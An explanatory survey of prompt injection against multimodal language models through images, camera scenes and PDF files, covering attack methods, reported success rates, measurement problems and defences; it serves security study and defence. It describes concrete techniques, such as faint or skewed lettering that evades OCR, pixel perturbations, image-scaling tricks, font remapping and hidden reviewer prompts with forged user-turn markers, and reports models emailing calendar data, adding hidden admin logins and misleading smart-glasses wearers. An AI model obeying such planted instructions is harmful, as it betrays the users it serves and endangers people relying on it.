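# Prompt injection through images and documents in multimodal language models, and its passage between agents of different model families

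## What is prompt injection, and how does a picture or a document reach a language model?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model. The attacker plants instructions in material that the model should treat as data, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them as though they came from its user. Many language models are now multimodal, meaning they accept images, and sometimes audio, as well as text. An attacker can also plant instructions for these models in a photograph, a screenshot, a scanned letter or a PDF file.

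An office worker receives a supplier's invoice as a PDF and asks an assistant to summarise it. The invoice contains, among its line items, a sentence telling the assistant to report a different bank account for the payment. The assistant should ignore the sentence or warn the worker about it, and give the supplier's real account. If it follows the instruction instead, it gives the worker a false one. The harm can go further if the assistant is an agent, a language model that can act through tools such as email, files or a browser. An agent acts by issuing a tool call, a structured request that the surrounding software executes, and in this case the call could make the payment itself.

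In a direct prompt injection, the attacker types into the model's input. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, named a second kind, indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker has no access to the system and leaves text where the system or its user will pick it up. The text might be on a page that a search engine retrieves, in an email that an assistant will process, or in a snippet that someone copies from a website and pastes into a chatbot. When the researchers tried this on the Bing chatbot in Microsoft's browser, instructions on a web page steered the model even when a visitor could not see them.

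A jailbreak differs from a prompt injection, although both make a model do something it should not. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and wants an answer that the model should refuse to give, whereas in the invoice case the user is the victim. Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about the security of language models, complained that people kept confusing the two terms. The research literature also mixes them, and Greshake and colleagues count users who get round a chatbot's content restrictions as direct injectors. The difference matters because developers train models against jailbreaks by teaching them to recognise harmful requests, and a request to state a bank account number is wrong only because of where it comes from.

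### Why a model can mistake data for instructions

A language model processes a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. That sequence contains the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the contents of the invoice. Markers show where each part comes from. Developers train models to give the developer's and the user's words more authority than text that a tool has fetched, but the model still has to apply that ranking itself.

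In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can stop SQL injection with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never treats the input as a command. A language model has no equivalent guarantee, because it only predicts the next token from everything before it. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete remedy of this kind, and advises designers to limit what a model can do if an injection succeeds.

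Before processing text, a language model replaces each token with a vector, its embedding. A given word gets the same embedding whether it appears in the user's request or in the invoice. In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the embeddings differ. They applied a fixed rotation to the embeddings of all data tokens, so that data and instructions were represented differently from the first layer onward, and then gave several small open models ordinary instruction training with no examples of attacks. Compared with the same models without the rotation, the average success rate of injections fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one test set and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another. The lack of a label separating data from instructions is therefore part of the reason injections work, but probably not all of it, since many attacks still succeeded on the second set.

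An ordinary model identifies who is speaking mostly by how the text sounds, according to *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026). The researchers trained small classifiers to identify, from a model's internal activity, which source the model attributes a token to. The training text was identical under every marker, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the markers. The researchers then took a conversation about gardening, removed its markers and labelled it all as user text. For passages in the style of the model's reasoning, the classifiers still assigned an average probability of 85% to the model's reasoning and 2% to user text.

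Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the success rate also rose with this confusion, from 2% where the measured confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. That correlation could have another cause, but Ye and colleagues also tested the effect of style directly. They wrote attacks containing forged reasoning, then reworded the forgeries to remove the model's characteristic phrasing while keeping the argument. The success rate dropped from 61% to 10%. (Some of these attacks were jailbreaks by the definition above, but the paper counts them as prompt injection when the user's message imitates a more trusted source.) This implies that a sentence in the invoice that sounds like a user's request has a fair chance of being treated as one, whatever marker precedes it.

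### How an image becomes model input

Those experiments used text. A picture goes through more steps to reach the language model, and LLaVA, an open multimodal model from 2023, is a simple example.

The software first cuts the picture into small square patches. In LLaVA's case they measure 14 pixels on each side, so a picture of 224 by 224 pixels yields 256 of them. A vision encoder, a separate neural network trained on pictures and their captions, then turns the patches into vectors. It lets the patches influence one another on the way, so that the vector for one patch also reflects what surrounds it. These vectors do not yet fit the language model, and a further step, the projection, converts them to the format of text embeddings. In LLaVA the projection is a single matrix. Finally the software joins the converted vectors to the embeddings of the user's words, and the language model processes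 the whole as one sequence. In symbols:

y = D( E(t) ‖ P(V(i)) )

Here t is the text, i is the image, E looks up the text's embeddings, V is the vision encoder, P is the projection, ‖ joins the two sequences, D is the language model, and y is its output.

The software never turns a sentence in the picture into characters along this path, so a filter that searches the incoming text for suspicious phrases cannot find it. The model can read the lettering only because its training has linked such patterns of pixels with words, and how well it reads depends on its design. PandaGPT, another open model from 2023, used an encoder that compressed an entire picture into one vector, the same size as the vector its language model used for a single token, which leaves little room for a written sentence.

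The sentence on the invoice can thus reach the language model either as ordinary text embeddings or as image vectors produced by a separately trained network. Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) explain in *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs* that this separate training makes it difficult to create an image whose vectors match those of a written instruction.

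### Three routes for a document

A photograph can reach the model only as pixels, unless another program reads it first. The developer of the assistant can choose how a document reaches the model.

The software can extract the text layer, the machine-readable characters that most PDF files store alongside the layout. It can run optical character recognition (OCR), which converts the shapes of letters on the page into characters. Or it can send an image of the page to the model's vision encoder. The first two methods give the model text tokens, and the third gives it vectors computed from patches of the image.

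Suppose the invoice has the supplier's account number in ordinary print, a sentence in white text on the white page, and another sentence in small print inside the logo image.

| Content of the invoice | Text layer | OCR | Page image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account number in ordinary print | Exact characters | Characters, perhaps with a misread digit | Visible |
| White sentence on white paper | Delivered in full | Missing | Not visible |
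| Sentence inside the logo | Missing | Delivered, if the print is large enough | Visible, if the resolution is high enough |

The same file has produced different words on different routes, and a sentence an attacker hides in white text reaches only assistants that use the text layer. A worker who checks the page by eye sees roughly what the OCR program and the page image contain, so cannot notice that sentence. Software may also combine routes, for instance by sending extracted text together with page images, and then both planted sentences arrive. A plain scan has no text layer to extract unless someone has already run OCR and stored the result in the file.

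One weakness of OCR is that software often merges its text output with the rest of the model's input without recording that it came from an untrusted document. *Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) describes the common assumption that such output is neutral and can be handled much like a user's prompt. This is an argument about architecture, and the paper's experiments used only text.

How an instruction reaches a model can affect whether the model follows it, even when the wording is the same. In *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same documents, containing the same planted instructions, as text and as page images. They also gave one of the models, Qwen3-VL-8B, OCR transcripts of the pages, and it followed the instructions far more often from the transcripts than from the images.

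### From misleading labels to planted instructions

Text in pictures could mislead AI models before there were chatbots that could look at pictures. CLIP, a system that OpenAI announced in early 2021, matches pictures with words and cannot follow instructions. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, 2021) reported that single units inside CLIP respond to a concept in any form, so a photograph of a thing and its written name can have the same effect. OpenAI reported that researchers could therefore use a unit that responds to both piggy banks and dollar signs to make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank. The Decoder reported that CLIP classified an apple with a handwritten note reading "iPod" as an iPod. OpenAI called these typographic attacks and pointed out that pen and paper were enough to carry them out.

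A false label makes a system misidentify an object, but an injection changes what the system does, so it works only on systems that can take instructions. Greshake and colleagues had already constructed an example of a prompt hidden in an image when Bagdasaryan and colleagues attacked LLaVA and PandaGPT through pictures and sounds in July 2023. The attacks used adversarial perturbations, which are changes to the pixels or sound computed using the model's weights. Adding the instruction itself to the picture or recording did not work on these two models. One recording made PandaGPT output a phishing message. One picture made LLaVA talk like a pirate for the rest of the conversation, and in another case the model still described the picture correctly while following the planted instruction. The researchers presented these as proofs of concept on simple models. Later models read text in images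 much better, and in *Image-based Prompt Injection* (2026), Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues could steer OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo with words written into ordinary photographs, without access to its weights.

### What an attack success rate measures

The standard measure in this research is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed, but success is difficult to define.

Suppose a researcher runs the invoice attack 100 times on an agent that can make payments. In 30 runs, the false account number appears in the agent's output, sometimes only because the agent is warning the worker about it. In 8 runs, the agent issues a payment with the exact account and amount the attacker asked for. The researcher would report a success rate of 30% if any mention of the account number counts, or 8% if only the exact tool call counts.

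Published studies differ in how strictly they define a successful attack. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) counts an attempt as successful if the attacker's string appears in any argument of an action tool call. In *Repeat-After-Me*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) apply a loose rule to one goal and a strict rule to another. An attempt to steal private data succeeds if the output contains the data. An attempt to trigger a tool call succeeds only if the function and all its arguments match, and a statement that the model intends to make the call does not count. Against Claude Opus 4.7, they reached 90% on the first goal and 47% on the second, but because the goals differ as well as the rules, the gap cannot be attributed to scoring alone.

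Liu and colleagues offer a cleaner comparison because they scored the same responses twice, once for attempting the injected instruction and once for carrying it out exactly. In one test, page images contained an instruction to replace the answer with a random string of characters. Qwen3-VL-8B nearly always attempted the replacement but reproduced the string exactly in only 73% of cases. For GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the two scores were within five percentage points of each other. The gap differs between models, so a reader cannot correct for the looser rule by subtracting a fixed amount.

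Other choices move the figure too:

- **Competing task.** Nagaraja and colleagues sent GPT-4-turbo a picture with no request from a user, so the planted instruction had nothing to compete with.
- **Attacker's reach.** In Wang, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *Manipulating Multimodal Agents via Cross-Modal Prompt Injection*, the attacker also alters the user's own text, and another language model judges whether the attack worked.
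- **Number of tries.** Chen and colleagues allow up to 50 rounds of 32 candidate injections for each target. Before that search, their attack got the exact tool call from Claude Opus 4.7 in 6% of cases.
- **Baseline.** In a paper-reviewing task in *LongPIBench* (2026), a benchmark for injections in long documents, the model met the attacker's goal 3% of the time with no injection present.
- **Sample size.** The highest rate in the study of tool-calling agents, 60%, rests on 12 successes in 20 trials, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 39% to 78%.

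In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that comparing attack success rates requires the rates to estimate quantities worth comparing and the scoring to measure those quantities accurately. As an example of failing the first condition, they describe comparing the share of patients alive after two years on one drug with the share alive after three years on another. Their AI examples are jailbreaks, but the same reasoning applies to injections. The best inconspicuous attack by Nagaraja and colleagues got a model with no other task to produce a fixed phrase 64% of the time. The 47% rate for Claude Opus 4.7 is for getting exact tool calls from a model that had a user's real question to answer, after as many as 1,600 tries. Because the tests differ so much, these two rates can't show which model is easier to deceive.

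## How are instructions put into an image?

An attacker can write an instruction as text in a picture, or compute small pixel changes that push the model towards the same output. Another method exploits the software that shrinks a picture before the model receives it. If the model looks through a camera, the attacker can place a printed sign in view. The methods differ in what the attacker must know about the target and in how likely a person is to notice.

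### Lettering in the picture

Typographic injection, in which the attacker writes an instruction as legible text inside an image, requires the least of the attacker. It doesn't require access to the model's weights and can work on any model that reads text in images well enough. Nagaraja and colleagues tested it on GPT-4-turbo, varying the wording, position, size and colour of the text. They used everyday photographs from COCO, a public image collection, and sent each one five times per configuration to see whether the model would output the attacker's phrase instead of describing the photograph.

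Twelve wordings, written in bright purple letters in the middle of the photograph where any viewer would notice them, succeeded between 73% and 100% of the time. The researchers then tested the eight most successful wordings in smaller letters. None of 800 attempts worked at the smallest size, but 303 of 800 (38%) worked at three times that size.

To hide the text, they used a program that divides a photograph into regions, picked large, even surfaces such as pavement or water, and wrote on these in colours close to the background. When they matched the colour of each letter to the patch behind it, the attack succeeded at most 25% of the time. Blending the letters into the photograph pixel by pixel hid them best, but the success rate never rose above 10%, because the model often failed to detect the text either. Using a single colour for the whole sentence raised the rate to 41%. It rose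 to 64%, the figure quoted earlier, when the sentence also named the objects in the photograph and told the model to disregard them. The colour and position had not changed, so in some of the earlier failures the model could probably read the sentence but did not follow it.

Nagaraja and colleagues report no test with human viewers. The 64% therefore applies to text designed to be faint, and it is unknown how many people would overlook it.

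In July 2026 the AI security company DeepKeep demonstrated InkJect, an attack that uses near-invisible text in images, against newer models. IT-Online reported that the attacker places the image in a public repository, and the model retrieves it while working on a user's request. In one test, a developer asked for a basic information page on a website. The model also added a member login system with administrator credentials and gave the developer no sign of this. DeepKeep named four susceptible models, two from OpenAI (GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.2) and two from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6), and disclosed the problem to both companies. This vendor demonstration is evidence that the attack can work on these models, but it came without success rates, so how often the attack works is unknown.

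One of DeepKeep's techniques was white text on a white background. The two shades must differ slightly, by too little for a person to notice, because letters in exactly the same white as the background would leave no trace in the pixels. Riley Goodside had already used white lettering on a white picture in October 2023 to make a chatbot mention a shop's sale, according to Vivian (2026) in *AI 黑魔法（10）*. DeepKeep's other technique was to skew the text as if it were seen at an angle. This matters more for defenders because DeepKeep found that skewed text got past scanners that rely on OCR, while the models could still read it.

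Some image injections contain no text. NVIDIA's *Securing Agentic AI* describes picture puzzles in which a printer, a waving person and a globe together stand for a line of code that prints a greeting. A filter that searches images for written instructions would not detect these puzzles.

### Computed pixel changes

An adversarial perturbation also contains no lettering, and a person sees at most some faint noise. The attacker looks for the pixel changes that make a chosen output as likely as possible:

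maximise P( y* | t, i + δ ) over δ, with |δₖ| ≤ ε for every k

As before, i is the picture and t is the user's text. The attacker's chosen output is y*, and P is the probability the model assigns to y* given the text and the altered picture. The perturbation δ is a list of changes, one for each colour value of each pixel, and δₖ is one entry in that list. The bound ε is the largest change allowed to any colour value. These values usually run from 0 to 255, and the two studies below mostly use a bound of 16 steps, about 6% of the range.

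A language model produces its output one token at a time, so the probability of the whole output is a product:

P( y* | t, i + δ ) = ∏ₙ P( y*ₙ | y*₁ … y*ₙ₋₁, t, i + δ )

Here y*ₙ is the nth token of the output. In practice the attacker maximises the sum of the logarithms, which has its maximum at the same place and is easier to compute. Someone who has the model's weights can calculate how a small change in each colour value would affect this sum. The attacker's program moves each value slightly in the direction that increases the sum, trims any change that exceeds ε, and repeats. If the model's weights are secret, the attacker has to compute the perturbation on an open model and hope that it also works on the secret one.

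In *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to use a picture to change which question the model answered. In one test, the user asked whether a photograph of a sheep contained any cutlery, and the attacker wanted the model to respond as though the user had asked which animal was in it.

Their method adds a second aim to the objective above. The attacker first gives an open model the question about the animal together with a real picture of a sheep, and records the model's hidden states, the vectors it computes between input and output. The program then adjusts the cutlery photograph until the hidden states it produces, with the user's original question, come close to the recorded ones. In symbols, it tries to make this sum small:

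Σₗ ‖ Hₗ( t, i + δ ) − Hₗ( t*, i* ) ‖²

Hₗ stands for the hidden states at layer l, and t* and i* are the attacker's question and picture.

Yang and colleagues applied this to layers in the middle of the model, where it combines the question with the picture. They located these layers by training a small classifier on each layer to recognise dog breeds, and then changing the question. Rewording the question made little difference, but asking about a plant instead of an animal lowered the classifiers' accuracy by about 25% in layers 13 to 15 of one model. The choice of layer mattered less for the attack itself. Images optimised on early, middle and final layers steered one other model in 89%, 90% and 87% of cases.

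Across six open target models and three image collections, the attack succeeded in an average of 66% of cases on models other than the one used to compute the perturbation. The strongest earlier method tested averaged 41%. These averages use the best source model for each target, which a real attacker could identify only by testing. Success rates also varied widely. On Qwen2.5-VL, the newest target, the rate was between 13% and 29%, even though the researchers had computed the perturbation on its predecessor, Qwen2-VL. They tested no commercial models, and the attacker had to know the user's question in advance.

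Yang and colleagues also tried writing visible text into the picture, which succeeded in under 2% of cases. This contrasts with the results for GPT-4-turbo, perhaps because most of the open models in this test date from 2023 and may read lettering poorly. Perturbations therefore did best on models against which visible text rarely worked.

They are also fragile. The researchers had prepared their images to survive scaling, rotation, blur and added noise, but not compression. Converting them to JPEG, which discards fine detail, cut the success rate on one target from 90% to 6%.

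### Disturbing an answer and controlling it

A perturbation may change a model's answer without delivering the attacker's message. In *VisInject*, Liu and Lao (2026) measured the two effects separately. They used seven target phrases, including a web address, a false claim about an election and a request for the user's card number, and seven ordinary pictures (three photographs and four documents or screenshots).

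For each phrase, they first optimised an abstract-looking image on two, three or four open models at once, using a pool of 60 harmless questions so that the image would work whatever the user asked. A ready-made network then converted this image into faint noise, which they added to the ordinary pictures. They asked the models 15 questions about each altered picture and compared each answer with the same model's answer for the clean picture. The three groups of source models had nine model slots in total, so the experiment produced 7 × 7 × 9 × 15 = 6,615 pairs of answers.

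| What happened to the answer | Pairs (of 6,615) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Its wording differed clearly from the clean answer | about 4,390 | 66.4% |
| A judge model rated the change substantial or complete | about 3,080 | 46.6% |
| It contained anything related to the attacker's phrase | 50 | 0.756% |
| It contained the phrase or a close variant | 19 | 0.287% |
| It contained the phrase itself, verbatim or nearly so | 2 | 0.030% |

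The success rate would be 66% if every changed answer counted as a success, but almost zero if the answer had to contain the phrase itself. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, judged the answers. Liu and Lao had a second model, Claude Opus 4.7, label a sample of them, and the two models agreed well on which answers contained an injection.

The 66% is an average over four models. BLIP-2 gave the same answer to the altered and the clean picture in all 2,205 of its pairs, while the other three models changed their answers almost every time. Without BLIP-2, the share of answers with any trace of the attacker's phrase rises only to 1.1%.

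Two cases show what these traces looked like. In one, a model asked to extract the text from an altered screenshot of Python code instead described a web browser and printed the attacker's web address. In the other, the image was a shipping bill and the target phrase was the request for a card number. The model called the bill a payment receipt and invented fields for an account number and a bank name. The noise had brought the general subject of payments into the answer, but not the request. Such a partial effect is useless to an attacker who wants an assistant to state a particular bank account.

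Liu and Lao conclude that injections cluster on pictures that already contain text, where a web address or an account field would fit. The verbatim hits, which came from a screenshot, support this conclusion. Their wider count supports it less well, because the four text pictures account for 29 of the 50 traces and the three photographs for 21, or about seven per picture in both groups.

They also suggest that BLIP-2's design may protect it, since it condenses each picture into 32 vectors before passing it to the language model. But under the same limit on pixel changes, Yang and colleagues' images steered BLIP-2 in 81% to 96% of cases, which counts against this as a general rule. A likelier cause is that the network that produced the noise was not tuned for models of BLIP-2's type. Liu and Lao list this possibility too, but they did not test it by showing BLIP-2 the first, abstract image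 directly.

The two studies' results are compatible because they were obtained under different conditions. Yang and colleagues optimised each picture for a question they knew, and wanted a short answer on a new subject. They succeeded 99% of the time when they attacked the same model they had used to compute the perturbation. Liu and Lao wanted a specific phrase in response to any question, using noise that had passed through a second network. Perturbations can therefore control a model closely, but only if the attacker knows a great deal about the model and the conversation. Chen and colleagues note that earlier image attacks are much less effective against leading commercial models, especially when the attacker needs an exact output such as a complete tool call.

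### Text that appears when software shrinks the picture

Many systems shrink large images before passing them to the model. The software computes each pixel of the smaller image by combining several original pixels or selecting one of them. If it keeps one pixel from every four-by-four block, the model receives only one pixel in 16. An attacker who knows which pixels are kept can place text in only those pixels, which at full size are scattered among 15 times as many unaltered ones.

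Better shrinking methods blend neighbouring pixels. A common one, bicubic interpolation, combines 16 pixels into each new one, but it weights some much more heavily than others and always uses the same formula. An attacker can therefore work backwards from the small picture to the changes needed in the large one.

*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes an attack that hides text in the dark areas of an ordinary-looking picture. When the picture is shrunk, the background of these areas turns red and black lettering becomes visible against it. The company's engineers demonstrated such attacks on Google's Gemini through its command-line tool, web interface and API, and also on Vertex AI, Google Assistant and the AI service Genspark. They did not need any model's weights, but they had to know how each system shrinks pictures,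 which they worked out by sending test patterns such as checkerboards and concentric circles and studying the distortions.

In the demonstration on the command-line tool, the hidden text made the model email a user's calendar data to the attacker. The tool did not ask the user first, because the default configuration for Zapier, the connected automation service, approved every tool call automatically. Trail of Bits gives no success rates for any of these systems.

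Checking the original picture does not help the user here. Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size version while the model received the small one. Trail of Bits recommends that developers limit upload dimensions instead of shrinking images, or at least show users the picture the model will receive. Other processing steps may create the same vulnerability. The summary of a later Black Hat Europe talk, *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), mentions audio conversion and dithering, which imitates missing colours with patterns of dots.

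Shrinking an image can also hinder an attacker by making small lettering harder to read and averaging away some of the fine noise in a perturbation. Liu and Lao suggest this may also be why BLIP-2, which received images at half the width and height, did not react.

### Text in front of a camera

Robots and smart glasses send a model whatever their cameras see, so an attacker can inject an instruction by putting it on a sheet of paper in the camera's view. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who cannot query the system and knows only its name, not what its user will ask.

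Addressing a command to the chatbot by name made it more effective in a small preliminary test. The researchers told four chatbots to assume a particular name and showed them pictures containing a written command. All four followed a command addressed to that name, two followed a command that mentioned no name, and none followed a command addressed to somebody else.

The researchers then generated many candidate sentences and placed them on everyday objects, such as paper bags, in simulated scenes. They asked an open model to read the sentences back and kept the one it read most reliably. To choose a position for the text, they used CLIP to estimate which parts of a scene would attract a model's attention. On a real vehicle with cameras, the printed text succeeded in 80% to 98% of navigation trials, depending on which of six 2024 models controlled the vehicle.

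Those rates apply to favourable conditions. With GPT-4o the rate fell from 93% at a distance of one metre to 36% at five, and to 12% when the camera was at an angle of 60 degrees to the text. Volunteers still gave the text a middling legibility score at that angle, so the attack mostly failed while people could still read the text.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Devil in the Lens*, tested smart glasses, which matter more for safety because a blind or partially sighted wearer may depend on the model's answers. They placed printed instructions in real indoor settings, took more than 200 photographs with a pair of Meta's glasses, and gave the photographs to 12 models. A sign near a staircase, for instance, might tell the model to describe the way ahead as flat.

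Li and colleagues measured a 26% success rate for GPT-4o at one metre, while Ling and colleagues measured 93% at the same distance. Both studies used the same model and principle, but Ling and colleagues addressed the model by name in their text and counted a success whenever the attacker's chosen word appeared in the output. Li and colleagues averaged over six tasks and applied stricter rules. For example, when the attacker wanted the model to give a wrong direction, an attempt did not count as a success if the model attributed its answer to the sign.

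In bright photographs taken within two metres, every injection succeeded against Qwen3-VL-235B, whether it aimed to make the model refuse a task, send the wearer the wrong way or overlook a hazard. Other models were vulnerable only on some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash gave the wrong direction in 54% of cases but never overlooked a hazard, while Claude Sonnet never gave the wrong direction but overlooked a hazard in 62% of cases. Nearly all of these rates are multiples of 1/26, which suggests about 26 photographs per task, so a single photograph would change a rate by about four percentage points.

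A printed sign is easy to notice, although a blind wearer would not see it and others might take it for an ordinary notice. Li and colleagues also tried Chinese or German text, which a wearer may not understand, and fluorescent ink that shows only under ultraviolet light. They report that the models could still read these signs, but give no separate success rates. Attacks may succeed less often in a foreign language. When Ling and colleagues replaced English with Chinese, the success rate fell from 98% to 19% on GPT-4-turbo, though only from 95% to 88% on GPT-4o.

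Li and colleagues propose a defence that filters the picture before the model receives it. An OCR program finds all the text, and a small language model rates how likely each piece is to be a malicious instruction. The filter blurs the pieces that score above a threshold and leaves other signs readable. On Qwen3-VL-235B, it reduced the three rates of 100% to between 12% and 15%. It did much less in a few other cases, such as one task on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where the rate fell from 19% to 15%.

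Blurring only suspicious text is a compromise between protection and usefulness. Ling and colleagues found that masking all text in a picture gave the strongest protection, but a navigation assistant needs to read signs. The selective filter also works only if its OCR program finds the text, and DeepKeep's skewed lettering got past OCR scanners.

Li and colleagues also built a second defence, which works inside the vision encoder. It compares the vectors for the original picture with those for the blurred one, and where the two differ unusually, it moves the original vector towards the blurred one. On the navigation task it lowered the attack's success rate from 35% to 8% on one model and from 4% to zero on another. The simple filter had achieved the same reductions on both, so the experiment shows no benefit from the extra step.

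The table compares the methods by what the attacker needs and where each is most likely to fail.

| Method | Access needed | Visibility to a person | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain lettering | A way to get a picture to the model | Obvious | People and OCR filters can find it |
| Faint lettering | The same | Low by design, rarely tested on people | The model may miss it too |
| Adversarial perturbation | Weights of the target or a similar model, and sometimes the user's question | Faint noise | Seldom delivers an exact message, and weakens on other models or after compression |
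| Resizing | Knowledge of how the software shrinks pictures | Hidden at full size | Fails if the software does not shrink the picture or uses another method |
| Printed text in a scene | A place within the camera's view | Visible, unless in special ink | Fails at a distance or a steep angle |

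## What can a PDF or a scan hide from its reader?

Text hidden in a picture has to leave some trace in the pixels, but a PDF can hide text without one because the file stores what a viewer draws separately from what a program extracts.

A PDF stores each character on a page as a numerical code. A viewer looks up the code in the font and draws the matching shape, called a glyph. A program that extracts text looks up the same code in a different table, which lists the letter each code stands for. This table lets people search and copy text in unusual fonts and helps screen readers read documents aloud. Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, point out that the PDF standard does not require the drawn page and the extracted text to agree.

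### Where the page and the text layer come apart

The simplest hiding methods don't alter the fonts. An extraction program collects characters from the commands that draw the page, often without checking whether a person could see them. The white sentence on the invoice reached the assistant this way, and so can microscopic type and text placed beyond the edge of the page, although OCR and page images miss all three.

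Metadata, such as the title, author and keyword fields, is stored apart from the pages. An extractor that reads only the pages misses it, and it doesn't appear in page images or OCR output. It reaches the model only if the software also reads those fields and adds them to the input.

An attacker can change the table a font uses to convert character codes to letters, without changing the glyphs, so that a code that displays as R is extracted as A. A worker could then see the supplier's account number on an invoice while the assistant receives the attacker's. A filter for invisible text finds nothing, because every character in the file is visible.

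| Content | Text layer | OCR | Page image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in exactly the background colour | Delivered | Dropped | Dropped |
| Tiny type | Delivered by most programs | Dropped if too small to read | Dropped if too small to read |
| Text outside the page | Delivered by many programs | Dropped | Dropped |
| Metadata | Dropped, unless the software reads it separately | Dropped | Dropped |
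| Font with false character codes | False characters delivered | Visible characters delivered | Visible characters delivered |

Liu and Ming catalogued 25 ways a PDF's extracted text can differ from the visible page. The list includes hidden text, doctored fonts, and tables whose cells the file stores in a misleading order, so that an extractor may attach an amount to the wrong item. All 16 PDF-processing programs they tested were affected, ranging from Adobe Acrobat, with 9 of the 25 discrepancies, to Pdfium, with 22.

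The researchers then sent such files to seven commercial services in March 2026 and asked ordinary questions about them. They counted a discrepancy as affecting a model if the model repeated the false content in at least one of ten attempts. GPT-5.4 was affected by 21 of the 25 discrepancies, Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 15 and Gemini 3 by 12. None of the 1,260 control runs, on files without the manipulation, produced the false content. The manipulated files contained false claims and answers but no commands, so the test measures whether false content reached the models and was accepted as true. It does not show whether the models would have followed an instruction delivered in the same way.

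The software that reads the file mattered more than the model. Three Anthropic models of very different ability were affected by the same 15 discrepancies, but Sonnet 4.6 was affected by 19 when the researchers used the company's web chat instead of its programming interface. In Gemini's web chat, none of the 25 discrepancies worked on documents of 1, 40 or 80 pages, but 21 worked on a document of 120 pages. The service gave the user no sign of a change, but Liu and Ming infer that it switched from page images to text extraction, possibly to save money.

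### Hidden instructions to reviewers

Most experiments on hidden PDF text involve scientific peer review. Before a journal or conference accepts a paper, other researchers read it and recommend whether to publish it. Some of them upload the PDF to a chatbot and ask for a review, often against the rules. An author who expects this can hide an instruction to the chatbot in the paper, which makes the reviewer the victim, since the reviewer is the chatbot's user.

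In *Publish to Perish*, Collu, Salviati and colleagues (2025) trace the problem to June 2025, when several papers on the preprint server arXiv turned out to contain hidden text ordering AI reviewers to be positive. Authors have kept doing it. According to Retraction Watch's *Give this paper a good review* (2026), a publisher has retracted a biomechanical engineering paper that contained such a prompt. Separately, Nick Brown, who looks for problems in published research, found a hidden prompt inside a figure in a preprint. It was written in tiny letters that matched the colour of the graph, and it did not appear in the journal version.

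*Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (Keuper, September 2025) tested whether hidden text in a PDF reaches a model. Keuper placed a sentence above a paper's title in ordinary black type, in white, and in type too small to notice, then gave the PDF to several tools. All of them delivered the black sentence. ChatGPT's website and PyMuPDF, a common extraction program, also delivered the white and tiny versions, while Gemini's website delivered neither.

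Mistral OCR returned both hidden versions when Keuper gave it the PDF, but neither when he gave it an image of the page. Despite its name, it evidently used the text layer when there was one. To find out which words an assistant receives, a developer has to test the tool with a file like Keuper's.

Keuper next measured how an injected sentence affects the review. He asked ten models to rate 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR 2024, a machine learning conference. In one condition, he injected a sentence calling the paper very good and asking for high scores, and in another, a sentence calling it bad and asking for low ones. The table shows the share of ratings on the accepting side of the scale for five of the models, all from 2025 or earlier.

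| Model | No injection | Favourable injection | Unfavourable injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 54% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral Medium | 99% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 98% | 99% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14% | 17% | 13% |

Human reviewers favoured acceptance in 43% of their ratings. Most of the commercial models gave so many accepting ratings without any injection that a favourable sentence could add few more, so the unfavourable one is the better test of whether they follow injected instructions. Llama and two other open models barely reacted. More than half of their ratings were also numbers that are not on the conference's scale, and Keuper speculates that models which follow instructions precisely are easier to manipulate. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fits this explanation less well, since it made the same mistake in 56% of cases but still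 reacted strongly to the unfavourable sentence.

In this second experiment, Keuper put the sentences in plain text at the start of the user's message, before the converted paper, instead of hiding them in PDFs. A reviewer's own request might stand in the same place. The two experiments therefore test separately whether hidden text reaches the model and whether the model follows it, and the second probably favours the attack.

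### Testing the whole attack

In mid-2025, Collu and colleagues tested the full attack by manually uploading altered PDFs to commercial chatbots. Their tests included five prompts that real authors had used. These crude commands had no measurable effect on the ratings when GPT-4o reviewed two papers that the conference had rejected. GPT-4o could read hidden text of this kind, because it reported the text when the researchers asked. But it already rated the unaltered papers about 8 out of 10, so the commands had little room to raise the ratings.

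The researchers' own prompts worked better. The researchers worded the instruction as a preference of the person requesting the review and preceded it with an imitation of the marker that opens a user's turn. Across 26 rejected ICLR papers, this raised GPT-4o's average rating from 7.9 to 9.8.

They tried the other three models on only two papers. The average rating rose from 6.4 to 9.4 with OpenAI's o3, and from 7.2 to at most 8.2 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Usage limits on Claude Sonnet 4 allowed only one kind of attack, which used hidden text posing as a message from a user in distress to try to stop the review altogether. It succeeded in all 40 attempts, after other versions had failed dozens of times.

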